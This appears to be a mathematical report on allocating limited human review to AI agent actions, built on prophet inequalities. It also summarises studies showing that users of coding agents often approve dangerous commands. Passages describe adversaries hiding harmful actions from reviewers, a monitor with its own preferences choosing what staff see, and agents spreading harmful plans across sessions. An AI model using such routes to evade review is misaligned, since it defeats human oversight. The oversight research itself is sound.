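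Brüstle and colleagues use a lower threshold. They choose T so that the days on which the largest value reaches T account for three quarters of the prophet's total. With a perfect prediction, the staff review the worst action on all of those days, which immediately gives them 75%. The earlier proof for one review shows that they still get half if the prediction is useless. Let q be the probability that no action reaches T. The first T dollars and the surplus together give

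E[ALG] ≥ (1 − q) · T + q · (¾ · E[OFF] − (1 − q) · T).

The days on which no action reaches T account for the remaining quarter of the prophet's total, and each contributes less than T, so q · T is at least ¼ · E[OFF]. Substituting this gives

E[ALG] ≥ (q + 1/(4q) − ½) · E[OFF],

and the factor is smallest at q = ½, where it equals ½. A prediction of intermediate quality can only help, because as long as it isn't too high, it only steers the staff toward more valuable actions. If the company doesn't know α, the guarantee lies between ½ + α³/4 and ½ + α/4. No rule that keeps one half under useless predictions can get more than three quarters under perfect ones. If the company does know α, it can secure 1/(2 − α), which is 83% for α = 0.8.

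A "conservative" prediction here may understate the danger but must not exaggerate it, which is the opposite of what a safety team usually means by the word. An exaggerated warning makes the staff save their review for an action that never comes. If the company knows that its warnings are at most twice too high, it can halve them and accept a weaker guarantee. Brüstle and colleagues prove that if there is no limit to the exaggeration, consistency and robustness can add up to at most 1. A rule that secures 75% under correct predictions can then secure no more than 25% under wrong ones, and any gain above one half under correct predictions lowers the maximum under wrong ones by the same amount.

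### Learning while spending the budget

A company could also use the reviews themselves to improve its risk estimates. Research on learning to defer addresses this problem, and studies when a system should ask an expert instead of relying on its own prediction. The guarantees in this field usually limit the kind of regret that Saketos and colleagues measure, not the shortfall from a prophet.

The method that most closely matches a review budget appears to be that of Reid and colleagues (2024), which learns when to defer to a single expert under a fixed budget. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) report that it assumes a generalized linear model of the expert's performance, which they consider often too restrictive. In their experiments, their own method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% as many expert queries during training.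 But it starts from examples with known correct answers, and a review desk often can't tell whether an action was harmful without reviewing it.

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system learns during operation when to ask an expert and how to correct the expert's predictable errors. Each question carries a fee. Over T rounds, the system's regret grows at most like √T · log T. For a desk with 1,000 actions a day, the bound on average regret per action is about six times smaller after 100 days than after one. The fee does not cap the number of reviews, however. The company could raise it until the system asks for about 50 reviews a day, but the system might still ask for 80 on a bad day.

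The guarantee also requires that expected losses depend linearly on known features, that the system learns the true outcome after every round, and that asking an expert doesn't change the outcome. The last condition is natural for weather forecasts, an example Montreuil and colleagues use. It fails for human review of AI actions, because a reviewer who stops a deletion changes the outcome, and the company never learns how much damage the deletion would have done.

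Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, do work with a fixed budget. They divide human checks among many tasks in order to estimate an average for each task as accurately as possible. If the difficulty of each task were known, the best number of checks would be proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per check),

where difficulty is the variance that remains after making the best use of the AI's prediction. Their method learns the difficulties as it goes, and its shortfall from the best allocation shrinks like ln B/B² for a budget B. The proof assumes i.i.d. data within each task, so an agent update in the middle of the period would break it.

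This method reduces estimation error, not harm, so it can't replace a review threshold. It could help a company divide up the few reviews it sets aside for measuring how risky each kind of action is. On a survey with 68 questions, the difficulties ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If all the questions were equally important and cost the same to check, the hardest should get about three times as many checks as the easiest. Even so, the method saved at most 4.5% of the checks compared with dividing them equally. When kinds of action differ no more than these questions did, a company could check the same small number of random actions of each kind and lose little.

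## Many actions from the same model

Most of the guarantees so far require independent values. Actions from one model or one faulty instruction often aren't independent, and neither are the steps of a single task, because an agent that misreads the task repeats its mistake. The guarantee for one review can then fall from one half to almost nothing, although some kinds of dependence weaken it very little.

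### A session that keeps getting worse

Suppose an agent's session starts with an action worth 1. At each of up to ten later steps, the session ends with probability one half. Otherwise, the agent takes an action worth twice as much as the last. The agent might be copying customer records to an unprotected server in batches that double in size. The staff can review only one action in the session.

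If the current action is worth v, reviewing it gets the staff v. Waiting gets them 2v half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages v. The timing of their review therefore doesn't affect the average, and no rule averages more than 1.

The prophet knows where the session will end and reviews its last action. That action is worth 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ⅛, and so on, so each of the first ten possible endings adds ½ to the prophet's average. A session that runs to the end reaches 1,024 with probability 1/1,024, which adds 1. The prophet's average is

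10 × ½ + 1 = 6,

and the staff get 17% of it.

The proof of the one-half guarantee fails here at the only step that requires independence. Half the expected maximum is 3, so the staff review the action worth 4 if the session gets that far. They still have their review in 75% of sessions, so the proof counts 75% of the average surplus of the next action, which is worth 8 when it occurs. But those are exactly the sessions that ended early, so the staff have always used their review by the time an action worth 8 arrives. Over the whole session, the proof's formula gives a surplus of at least 5.6, while the staff actually get 0.25.

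If the eleven values had the same individual distributions but were independent, the prophet would average 9.4 and the best rule 6.6, or 70%.

### What survives any dependence

An adversary can make the example worse. Suppose the session continues with probability p at each step, and the harm grows by a factor of 1/p each time it continues. With eleven actions and p = 1%, the staff still average 1, but the prophet averages 10.9. Hill and Kertz showed in 1981 that if the values can depend on one another in any way, the best possible guarantee for n actions is 1/n. For the 200 actions in the afternoon example, that is 0.5%.

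The staff can easily get at least 1/n of the prophet's average value by picking the position in the stream with the highest average value and reviewing whatever arrives there. The largest of n averages is at least 1/n of their sum, and the prophet can't get more than that sum on average.

Bayrak and colleagues extend this guarantee to any combination of linear limits on divisible reviews, such as a daily time budget together with a cap on specialists' hours. The staff give each action 1/n of the share of a review that the prophet gives, on average, to an action of that value, instead of the one half used in their argument for a single budget. Each of the prophet's shares fits within every limit on its own, so n of them fit together after the staff divide each by n. The staff's plan doesn't depend on earlier values, so the guarantee holds even if the values are dependent. If reviews must be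 done whole, the staff can instead pick one position at random and consider only the action that arrives there.

With a quota of k equal reviews, the staff can choose k of the n actions at random. On average they get k/n of the total value of all actions, which is at least k/n of what the prophet gets. For 50 reviews and 1,000 actions, this guarantee is 5%, compared with 86% when the values are independent. On some streams, no method can do much better. Suppose 50 copies of one agent act in up to 20 waves, with identical actions in each wave. After each wave, there is a 1% chance of another, whose actions are 100 times as harmful as those in the wave before. If an action in the first wave is worth 1, the staff average at most 50, however they spread their reviews. The prophet uses all 50 reviews on the last wave that occurs and averages about 990.

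Dependence in the opposite direction is harmless. If the staff know that exactly one of today's actions is a payment release, each ordinary action they see makes it more likely that the release is still to come. Rinott and Samuel-Cahn proved in 1987 that under this kind of negative dependence, the best rule averages at least as much as it would if the values were independent.

### Faults that affect several actions

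Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner (2020), in *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations*, study values that share some of their causes. In review terms, each action's value is a weighted sum of possible faults,

v_i = a_i1·Y_1 + a_i2·Y_2 + … + a_im·Y_m,

where Y_j is the size of fault j today and a_ij ≥ 0 is how strongly that fault affects action i. The faults are independent. The staff know all the weights and the distributions of the faults, but when an action arrives they see only its total.

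Let c be the largest number of actions that one fault affects, and r the largest number of faults behind one action. Immorlica and colleagues prove guarantees of

1/(2e·c) ≈ 18%/c  and  1/(2e³·r) ≈ 2.5%/r,

and show that no rule can guarantee more than 1/c or 1/r, whichever is larger. If a fault affects at most four actions, for example, the staff can secure 4.6%, and the ceiling is 25% when four faults can combine in one action. These percentages are low, but they don't fall as the stream gets longer.

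A single threshold for all actions isn't enough. Suppose there are ten actions and ten faults. Fault 1 has a 1% chance of occurring and adds 100 to the first action. Each later fault is 100 times rarer than the one before and adds 100 times as much to its own action, but it also adds 1% of that amount to the preceding action. Each fault contributes about 1 to the prophet's average, for a total of about 10. When the staff see an action worth 100, its own fault has almost certainly occurred, but there is a small chance that the next fault is responsible and an action worth 10,000 follows. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch one fault is also met by the smaller amount the next fault adds to the same action, so the staff use their review one action too soon and average only about 1. If they ignore every second action, no fault affects more than one of the remaining actions, and the staff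 average about 5.

Under the general rule, the staff also ignore some actions, deciding at random in advance to keep each one with probability 1/c. They split each kept action's value into a fresh part, which comes from faults that affected no earlier kept action, and a bonus, which comes from all other faults. Their threshold is half the expected maximum of the fresh parts. The proof for one review still works because it only requires each fresh part to be independent of whether the review is still available, and a bonus can only add to what the staff collect. On average, they therefore get at least half of the largest fresh part.

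The last step is to find how much of the original value is fresh. The day's worst action stays in consideration with probability 1/c. Each of its faults affects at most c − 1 other actions, and the probability that the staff have dropped all of them is at least 1/e. So on average at least 1/(e·c) of the worst action's value is fresh, and the guarantee is half of that.

The median threshold, which works for independent values, fails here. If harmful actions are rare, the median of the day's largest fresh part is zero, so the threshold is zero and a one-cent bonus on the first action is enough to use up the review.

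If each fault adds the same amount to every action it affects, a fixed threshold does secure a constant share of the prophet's value, however many actions each fault affects. Without that condition, the benefit of a larger review quota depends on how many actions a fault can affect. If a fault can affect only a few, the guaranteed share approaches 100% as the quota grows, but the proof's constants are so large that it gives no guarantee for quotas below many trillions of reviews. A larger quota doesn't raise the ceiling of 1/r if a fault can affect any number of actions, because an adversary can send more copies of each action.

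### A shared term or a shared multiplier

A flaw in the model can affect every action. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple ways this could happen. In both, each action has its own independent part X_i, and all actions share one random quantity Z. The staff know all the distributions but see only the combined value.

**An added term.** If v_i = Z + X_i, the staff can set the threshold T at half the expected maximum of the X's and secure one third. When Z alone reaches T, they review the first action and get at least Z. When it doesn't, a version of the proof for one review shows that they average at least T. Altogether they average at least the larger of Z and T, and

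max(Z, T) ≥ ⅓ · Z + ⅔ · T = ⅓ · (Z + E[max X_i]),

whose average is a third of the prophet's.

The staff can improve on this by reviewing the last action if they haven't used their review, since that action is worth at least Z. Doing this and choosing a better threshold raises the guarantee to 41%. No rule of this form can guarantee 47.5%, because a large Z can put an otherwise harmless action over the threshold. Correa and colleagues leave open whether another kind of rule could guarantee 50%. Staff who know Z can subtract it from every value, which restores the 50% guarantee.

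If the actions' values share an unknown multiplier Z, so that v_i = Z · X_i, no rule can guarantee more than 1/n, the same as for arbitrary dependence. This is surprising because it seems the staff could learn Z from the first few actions and then use an ordinary threshold.

In the proof, the adversary first spreads Z over so many orders of magnitude that the size of a value is uninformative, and only the ratios between values can help the staff. Each X_i takes the same very large top value with a small probability, and a lower value otherwise. The top value is so large that the staff collect almost nothing unless they review an action that has it. But the adversary sets each action's lower values much closer to the top than those of the action before. Nearly every action therefore has a much higher value than the one before it, whether or not it has reached the top. The staff learn that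 an action was at the top only when the next value fails to rise, and by then that action has already run. Their chance of reviewing a top action is about the same as if they had picked a position in advance, and the prophet's chance is n times as large.

Even a rough estimate of Z helps. The earlier proof for independent values shows that a fixed threshold τ secures at least the smaller of τ and E[OFF] − τ. Suppose the company knows that today's multiplier Z is between L and 2L. It can set the threshold at two thirds of the expected maximum when Z = L, which is one third of the expected maximum when Z = 2L. The staff then secure at least one third of the prophet's value throughout this range. If the range spans a factor of f instead of 2, the same argument gives 1/(1 + f), or about 9% for a factor of ten.

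### Which pattern fits a faulty model

An update that makes the model fail three times as often at everything acts as a multiplier, because it triples the value of every review. A fault acts more like an added term if it has the same side effect each time, such as a logging tool that sends a password to an outside server whenever the agent acts. Faults in the model itself probably act as multipliers more often, and there is no useful guarantee for that case.

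But the impossibility result depends on the staff seeing only the product of damage and failure rate. A company can often estimate an action's possible damage separately from the model's current reliability. Suppose the failure rate is unknown but the same for all actions, and the damages are independent of it and of each other. The staff can then ignore the failure rate and review the first action whose damage reaches half the expected maximum damage. The same action is the worst one whether the model fails 0.1% or 10% of the time, and the staff secure half of the prophet's value. This is an inference from the one-review theorem, and it suggests that a review tool should store damage and failure probability as separate scores, since a single risk score can lose information the guarantee requires.

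The argument fails if the fault affects some kinds of action more than others. For example, an update that triples the failure rate only for deletions changes which actions should be reviewed, but a ranking by damage alone would not reflect this.

### Whole sessions as the unit of review

When the dependence comes from a shared task, the company may be able to confine it to single sessions. Correa and colleagues show that if each value depends on at most d others, in any way at all, the staff can secure

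1/(3(d + 1)).

The method divides the actions into at most d + 1 groups so that no two actions in a group depend on each other, then considers only the actions in one randomly chosen group. The factor of 3 allows for groups whose values are independent in pairs but not all together. If separate sessions are fully independent, the staff can form one group from the first action of every session, another from the second, and so on. The ordinary guarantee of one half then applies within the chosen group, which gives an overall guarantee of 1/(2m) for sessions of up to m actions, or about 4.5% for eleven actions per session.

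Staff can do much better if they choose what to review after the sessions are complete. Suppose 100 sessions like the doubling example run one after another, and the staff have one review for all of them. If they must decide about each action as it arrives, the best rule is to wait for a session that reaches 1,024. Waiting within a session loses nothing on average, and if the session ends, they still have the review for the next one. This rule gets them 95 on average, while the prophet, who sees all 100 sessions before choosing, gets 226.

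If each agent works on an isolated copy of the system and its changes take effect only when the session ends, the staff can see how bad a session became before deciding whether to review it. The best rule then averages 183, even if a review averts only the harm of the session's worst action.

| What the staff decide on | Average | Share of the prophet's value |
|---|---|---|
| Each action as it arrives | 95 | 42% |
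| Each session once it is complete | 183 | 81% |

The guarantees for independent values apply again, this time to sessions instead of individual actions. The staff are guaranteed at least half of the prophet's expected value with a single review and 86% with 50, even if the sessions are of different kinds. These figures assume that every session takes the same time to review. If one long session could fill the whole time budget, the guarantee is 32%.

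Some work can't be isolated, because the agent has to send real messages or change a live system. A reviewer could then stay with a session from its first action to its last. In the doubling example, this takes an average of two reviews per session, since half of the sessions end after one action. It averts an average harm of 11 per session, because each of the eleven possible actions has an average value of 1. The reviewer spends the extra time in the sessions that turn out to be dangerous. Because an occasional session needs eleven reviews, the company has to set one review budget for many sessions together, not a separate budget for each.

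Grouping actions by session doesn't remove dependence that comes from outside the sessions. If 40 sessions read the same faulty instruction file, they can all go wrong together, so the natural unit of review is the file and everything that depends on it. A weakness in the model affects every session, so the company still needs an estimate of the day's failure rate or separate scores for damage. Grouping also relies on agents not spreading a harmful plan over several sessions in response to the reviews.

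## A stream with no reliable distribution

The guarantees so far rely on a distribution, a log of past actions or at least some limit on how the stream can behave. A company may have none of these, for instance when it has just switched to a new model or when its agents change what they do in response to reviews. Staff who know only that the value of a minute of review varies by a factor of at most 1,000 can still secure about 12.6% of the prophet's value. Without such a range, staff with 50 reviews for 1,000 actions can secure 5%, and only if they choose at random.

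### An adversary writes the whole stream

Suppose an adversary knows the staff's rule and fixes every action in advance. Marchetti-Spaccamela and Vercellis (1995), in *Stochastic on-line knapsack problems*, proved that no rule without randomness can then guarantee any positive share of the prophet's value. Two streams are enough to show this, like the earlier pair in which a $1 action is followed by either nothing or a $1 million action.

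The staff can do badly even when no review has a huge value. Suppose every review is worth $1 per minute and the staff have 60 minutes. The first action needs a one-minute review. If the staff skip it, nothing else arrives and they get zero. If they do it, a 60-minute review arrives that no longer fits, and they get $1 instead of $60. A shorter first review would make their share of the best possible total even smaller.

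Letting the staff change their minds doesn't help enough. They might pause actions for an evening session and release one to make room for another. Gehnen and Stocker, in *Stealing from the Dragon's Hoard*, report that rules without randomness still have no guarantee in this setting, while a randomized rule guarantees half.

When decisions are final, randomness guarantees much less. Suppose each action is worth a million times as much as the one before, and an adversary chooses where the stream stops. Almost all the value is then in the last action. The staff's chances of reviewing the 1,000 positions add up to at most 50, so at least one position has a chance of 5% or less, and the adversary stops there. No rule can therefore guarantee more than the 5% that random choice guarantees even when values are dependent. *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* (Ghuge, Singla and Wang,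 2025) gives a limit of the same order of magnitude for fully adversarial streams, the budget divided by the number of requests.

### A threshold that rises as time runs out

The staff can do better if they know a range for the values. Zhou, Chakrabarty and Lukose (2008), in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, studied advertisers who bid for search keywords on a fixed budget. They assumed that each purchase is tiny compared with the budget and that value per dollar always lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. With minutes of review in place of dollars, the best possible guarantee is

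1/(ln(U/L) + 1).

Both this figure and the rule that achieves it come from one family of streams. In each stream, the value per minute starts at L and rises slowly toward U, with enough actions at every level to fill the whole budget B. The stream may stop at any level x, in which case the prophet spends the entire budget at x per minute and gets x·B.

Say the staff want a share 1/ρ of the prophet's total wherever the stream stops. At level L they need L·B/ρ, which takes a share 1/ρ of their time. When the level rises from x to x + dx, the prophet's total grows by B·dx, so the staff must add B·dx/ρ. At x per minute, that takes another dx/(ρ·x) of their time. Over the full range they need a share

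1/ρ + (1/ρ) · ∫_L^U dx/x = (1 + ln(U/L))/ρ

of the budget. This can't exceed 1, so the smallest possible ρ is 1 + ln(U/L).

By the time the level reaches x, the staff have used a share z = (1 + ln(x/L))/ρ of their time. Solving for x gives the threshold

Ψ(z) = (L/e) · (U·e/L)^z.

The staff review an action if its value per minute is at least Ψ(z), where z is the share of the budget they have used. At first Ψ(z) is below L, so they review every action.

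For U/L = 1,000, the guarantee is 1/(6.91 + 1), or 12.6%. If values run from $1 to $1,000 per minute and the staff have eight hours, the threshold rises like this:

| Minutes used | Minimum value per minute |
|---|---|
| up to 61 | none |
| 200 | $10 |
| 340 | $100 |
| 480 | $1,000 |

The rule also works on streams that don't rise steadily. Suppose the staff have used a share Z of the budget by evening. If they have used less than the first 61 minutes, they have reviewed every action. Otherwise, every action they passed over was worth less than Ψ(Z) per minute, because the threshold never falls, so the prophet can get at most Ψ(Z)·B from those actions. The staff have collected at least the threshold for each minute they used, which adds up to at least Ψ(Z)·B/(ln(U/L) + 1), the promised share of the prophet's maximum. Actions that both the staff and the prophet review only bring the two totals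 closer together.

The 12.6% figure is the limit for very short reviews. If reviews take up to five minutes, the same argument gives about 11%. With known distributions, the guarantee for such reviews was 90%, so the lack of a forecast greatly lowers the worst-case guarantee.

Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one holds every day, not just on average. It holds even against an adversary who watches the staff and picks each action in response. In a 2007 workshop version of the paper, Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose compare the rule behind this guarantee with a simpler one, which draws a single fixed threshold at random from a list of levels, each double the last. The simpler rule collects an amount of the same order on average, but it can collect nothing on a given day, and it fails if the adversary learns the threshold before choosing the stream.

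However, the rule guarantees only a share of whatever arrives. If agents respond to reviews by proposing more dangerous actions, the staff may still get their 12.6% while far more harm gets through than before.

The range doesn't have to be precise. The staff can choose L, because ignoring every action worth less than $1 per minute loses at most $480 in an eight-hour day. Setting U too high also does limited harm, since a range of one million instead of 1,000 lowers the guarantee only to 6.7%. Setting U too low is more dangerous, because an action far above it may arrive when no time is left.

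The rule tends to be too cautious on ordinary streams. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, it earned about 40% of what an all-knowing bidder would have earned and left $425 of a $1,000 budget unspent. They then let the bidder become less choosy once the remaining money would cover everything still to come. This nearly doubled the profit, and they prove that the modified rule never does worse than the original. A review desk that knows roughly how much work is left in the day could do the same.

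If the adversary chooses the actions but not their order, the staff can secure a constant share without knowing any range. *Knapsack Secretary is not 1/e-Competitive* (2026) shows that this share falls below the secretary rule's 1/e when review times differ.

### A few planted actions

Assuming that an adversary controls the whole stream is often too pessimistic. For example, 990 of the day's actions might be ordinary and arrive in random order, while ten come from a source that someone has tampered with. Argue and colleagues study such streams, in which the adversary chooses the planted actions and when they arrive, and nobody can tell them from the rest.

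One planted action can ruin a rule that learns from early arrivals. For example, if one worth $1 million arrives during the secretary rule's observation period, no later action exceeds it and the staff never use their review.

Ghuge and colleagues avoid this by tying the threshold to the pace of spending instead of to past values. For equal reviews, their rule charges a price of

starting price × e^(ε · (reviews used − reviews planned by now)),

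and the staff review an action if its value covers the price. The planned number rises in a straight line through the day. With ε = 0.1, a desk that is ten reviews ahead of schedule charges 2.7 times the starting price, and one that is ten behind charges 37% of it.

Planted actions can use up reviews only if their values cover a price that keeps climbing. If they push the price so high that the rule has to stop, the staff have already collected a great deal. If they don't, reviews remain for the ordinary actions, which the random order spreads over the day. The staff secure a share 1 − O(ε) of what a prophet would get from the ordinary actions alone, however many planted ones there are. (O(ε) stands for a constant times ε.)

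This result requires an estimate of the prophet's total that is correct to within a known factor β. It also assumes the adversary chooses the planted actions before the ordinary ones get their random arrival times, so it doesn't cover an adversary who reacts to the reviews.

The budget has to be large as well. For a single budget, the proof uses at least

20 · ln(β/ε)/ε²

reviews. Taking its constants at face value, a guarantee of one half needs roughly 100,000 reviews a day, even if the estimate is correct to within a factor of ten. It gives nothing for 50 reviews.

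The 2021 rule by Argue and colleagues needs a budget that grows even faster, as 1/ε⁴. If the value is spread over many actions, the rule secures a share of 1 − α − O(ε), where α is the planted fraction of the stream. Otherwise it secures only a constant share, and the constant in the proof is below 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Ghuge and colleagues also use their pricing rule when there is no adversary and the company has one logged request for each future one. The rule then comes within O(ε) of the prophet's value, even if the actions have different distributions and draw on several budgets. The required budget is of order ln⁴(nm/ε)/ε⁶, where m is the number of budgets. For 1,000 actions, one budget and ε = 0.1, that is about seven billion reviews before any constant factor, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a desk of this size. It is better suited to online advertising, one of the applications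 they have in mind.

Even with enough reviews, the result for planted actions may not be what a safety team needs. Its benchmark leaves out the harm that the planted actions could do. The result also counts the estimated value of every action the staff review. If the planted actions only look dangerous, the staff can meet the guarantee by reviewing those harmless actions while ordinary risks get through.

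Tampering is easier to handle if the adversary can only raise the values of existing actions and the original values are independent with known distributions. The increases then work like the bonuses from shared faults, so staff with one review can still secure half of what the prophet would have got from the original values, again provided that the estimates reflect real harm.

### When an agent chooses what the staff see

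A company might let an AI monitor read every action and refer one to the staff for the last review. If training has left the monitor with preferences of its own, the staff may not see the action they would have picked. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this kind of problem for cases such as an investor relying on a financial consultant. Applying the paper's model to AI review is this report's inference.

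In their model, n options arrive one at a time, drawn from distributions that the company and the monitor both know. Each option has one value for the company and another for the monitor. The company announces in advance which options it will accept. The monitor sees each option as it arrives and must either propose it or pass on it permanently. The monitor can make only one proposal, and if the company rejects it, both get nothing.

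They give an example with two actions:

| Action | Chance | Value to the company | Value to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 1 | 3 |
| First | 25% | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 25% | 4 | 16 |

If the company searched for itself, it would take the first action when that action is worth 8 and the second otherwise, for an average of 5. If it instead accepts whatever the monitor proposes, the monitor always waits for the second action, because waiting is worth 5.5 to the monitor on average and proposing the first is worth 3. The company then gets 4.

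The company can improve on this by refusing the second action whenever the monitor values it at 16. Waiting is then worth only 1.5 to the monitor, so the monitor proposes the first action when the company would accept it, which is when it is worth 8. The company averages 4.25, although it sometimes refuses an action worth 4 to it.

With more actions the loss can be much larger. In the worst case, each option is worth 1 to the company with probability 1/n and nothing otherwise. Its value to the monitor is independent of its value to the company and is one of n levels, each vastly higher than the last. If the company did the search itself, it would find an option worth 1 at least 63% of the time.

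The monitor holds out for a higher level as long as the company might still accept one. If the company accepts one level early and a higher one later, the monitor skips the early option, so the company gains nothing by accepting it. The levels worth accepting can therefore only go down during the day. That leaves at most 2n − 1 useful combinations of level and time, and each produces a valuable option with probability 1/n². Without randomness, the company's chance of getting a valuable option is at most about 2/n, or 1% for 200 actions. Braun and colleagues show that random acceptance doesn't change the order of magnitude. The company can always secure 1/n by accepting proposals only at the position with the highest average value.

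This example needs extreme preferences, since for 200 actions the monitor's highest value exceeds its lowest by a factor with more than 1,800 digits. Two parameters, α and β, give more realistic bounds. α is the ratio between the monitor's highest and lowest values, and β (not the β of the previous section) is the largest factor by which the monitor's value for an option can differ from the company's. The table omits constant factors and compares the company's result with what it would get from its own best search as the actions arrive, which is at least half of the prophet's value.

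| Condition | The company can secure | No rule can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the monitor's values | 1/n | 1/n |
| The monitor can make k proposals or see k actions ahead | k/n | k/n |
| Ratio α, and the company sees the monitor's value for the proposal | log log α / log α | log log α / log α |
| Ratio α, and the company knows only how those values are distributed | 1/(√α · log α) | 1/√α |
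| Ratio α, and the company never learns those values | 1/α | 1/α |
| Factor β, and the company sees the monitor's value for the proposal | 1/log β | log log β / log β |
| Factor β, and the company never learns those values | 1/β | 1/√β |

Knowing what the monitor gains from a proposal helps a lot. If α grows from 1,000 to one million, the bound in the fifth row falls by a factor of 1,000, but the bound in the third row falls by less than half.

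The loss almost disappears if the monitor sees all the options before it proposes one. The company announces that it will accept any proposal worth at least a threshold T to it, and the monitor picks its favorite among those. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved in 2018 that the company then secures a constant share of the prophet's value. *Algorithmic Delegation* (Shin, 2026) describes the connection to prophet inequalities.

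The proof for a single review shows why this works. Let T be half the expected maximum and p the probability that at least one option reaches T. The company gets T whenever an option reaches it. If only one does, the company also gets that option's surplus over T, because the monitor has no other choice. For each option, the chance that no other reaches T is at least 1 − p and doesn't depend on the option's own value. The sum is the same as before, so the company gets at least half of the prophet's value, whatever the monitor prefers.

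A company that can hold actions for an hour should therefore let the monitor read the whole batch before referring any action for review. As in the earlier case, the delay gives the staff more information, but here it also means the monitor doesn't have to save reviews for actions that might appear later in the batch.

Using several monitors may help too. Shin reports that if each agent benefits only when its own proposal wins, competition improves their proposals, and the principal doesn't need to know the distributions. The effect depends on how much the agents differ and what they know, so copies of one model might add little.

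All of this assumes that the monitor works out its best response to the announced rule, and current systems may not. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models and found that incentives described in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models completed tasks. If an AI monitor ignores announced rules, the worst case becomes less likely, but the company can't steer the monitor by refusing certain proposals.

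### Choosing reviews at random

In the delegation model, chance still decides which actions occur. Suppose instead that an adversary who knows the staff's rule hides one bad action among 1,000 that look exactly alike. If the rule always picks the same 50 positions, the adversary can place the bad action outside them every time. If the staff pick 50 at random, they find it with probability k/n = 50/1,000 = 5%.

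Random reviews find the action with probability 5% wherever it is, so the other side can't push the figure lower. No rule can guarantee more, because the chances of review add up to at most 50 over the 1,000 positions, so at least one position has a chance of 5% or less.

The staff didn't need randomness when they knew the distributions. A randomized rule picks among fixed rules at random, and its expected result on a known stream is the weighted average of their results, so at least one fixed rule does at least as well. But an opponent who knows the rule can choose the worst stream for any fixed rule. Mixing the rules then helps because a stream that is bad for one may be good for another.

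The rising threshold didn't need randomness against an adversary because each review was so short that staff could divide their time among the possible levels of value on the same day. When there is only one bad action and a review can't be divided, staff can only spread the probability of review across those levels, which requires randomness.

The 5% holds only if nobody can predict the draw. A reviewer who picks exactly 50 actions a day becomes more predictable as the day goes on, because the number of reviews left helps predict the next one. If the staff review each action with a separate 5% chance, nobody can use past reviews to predict future ones. The number of reviews then varies by about seven from day to day, so the budget has to be flexible.

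The staff can also do better than giving every action an equal chance of review if they can see how much damage each action could do. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions could each do $100,000 of damage if they were bad, and the other 900 could each do $1,000. With equal chances, an opponent who hides one bad action among the 100 causes an expected loss of $95,000. If the staff use all 50 reviews on those 100 actions, the expected loss falls to $50,000. In general, they should raise the chance of review for the most damaging kinds of action until the expected damage that gets past review is the same for every kind they check.

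A company can combine random reviews with a threshold. If it sets aside ten of its 50 reviews for random checks, a bad action that looks routine has about a 1% chance of review, whereas a threshold alone might never select it. If actions are independent and their distributions are known, Alaei's bound guarantees that the other 40 reviews still secure at least 68% of what a prophet would get with 50. The guarantee is 86% if all 50 reviews follow the threshold.

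## Permission prompts in coding agents

The guarantees so far assume that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action recognizes and stops it. With coding agents, the review is usually a permission prompt, in which the agent shows its user a command before running it and the user approves or refuses. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such approval steps in 15 of 21 production agent systems. In a test with more than 1,000 people, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. At that rate, the guarantee for a single review falls from one half to 6.8%.

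### One dangerous command per session

The test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it had no effect, because only the text was different. In all, 143 testers refused it. A classifier, a model that decides whether to block each command, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

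Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two refusal rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Real users might be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the classifier the default in place of prompts. The post says real users approve 97% of prompts, but most prompts are probably harmless, so this doesn't show how many dangerous ones they would catch. Among real sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't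 asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier was still optional then, so users who chose it may have given their agents different work from those who didn't.

People did better in two smaller experiments in which more of the prompts deserved a refusal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Some requests looked harmless on their own. For example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it built the file from raw invoice data that the user had said must not leave the company. One group saw an ordinary prompt, and another saw the user's original restriction and a sentence on what the action would do when combined with earlier steps.

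In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

| Reviewers | Prompts that deserved a refusal | Share of those refused (r) | r/2 |
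|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 37.9% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 29.8% |
| Yan, a model approves routine actions | 7 of 10 | 53.9% | 27.0% |

The tasks differed too much to attribute the higher rates to the mix of prompts alone. Better information seems to help. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a plain log with the same facts as the best prompt raised refusals to 67.5%. The further gain from arranging those facts well was too small to be certain.

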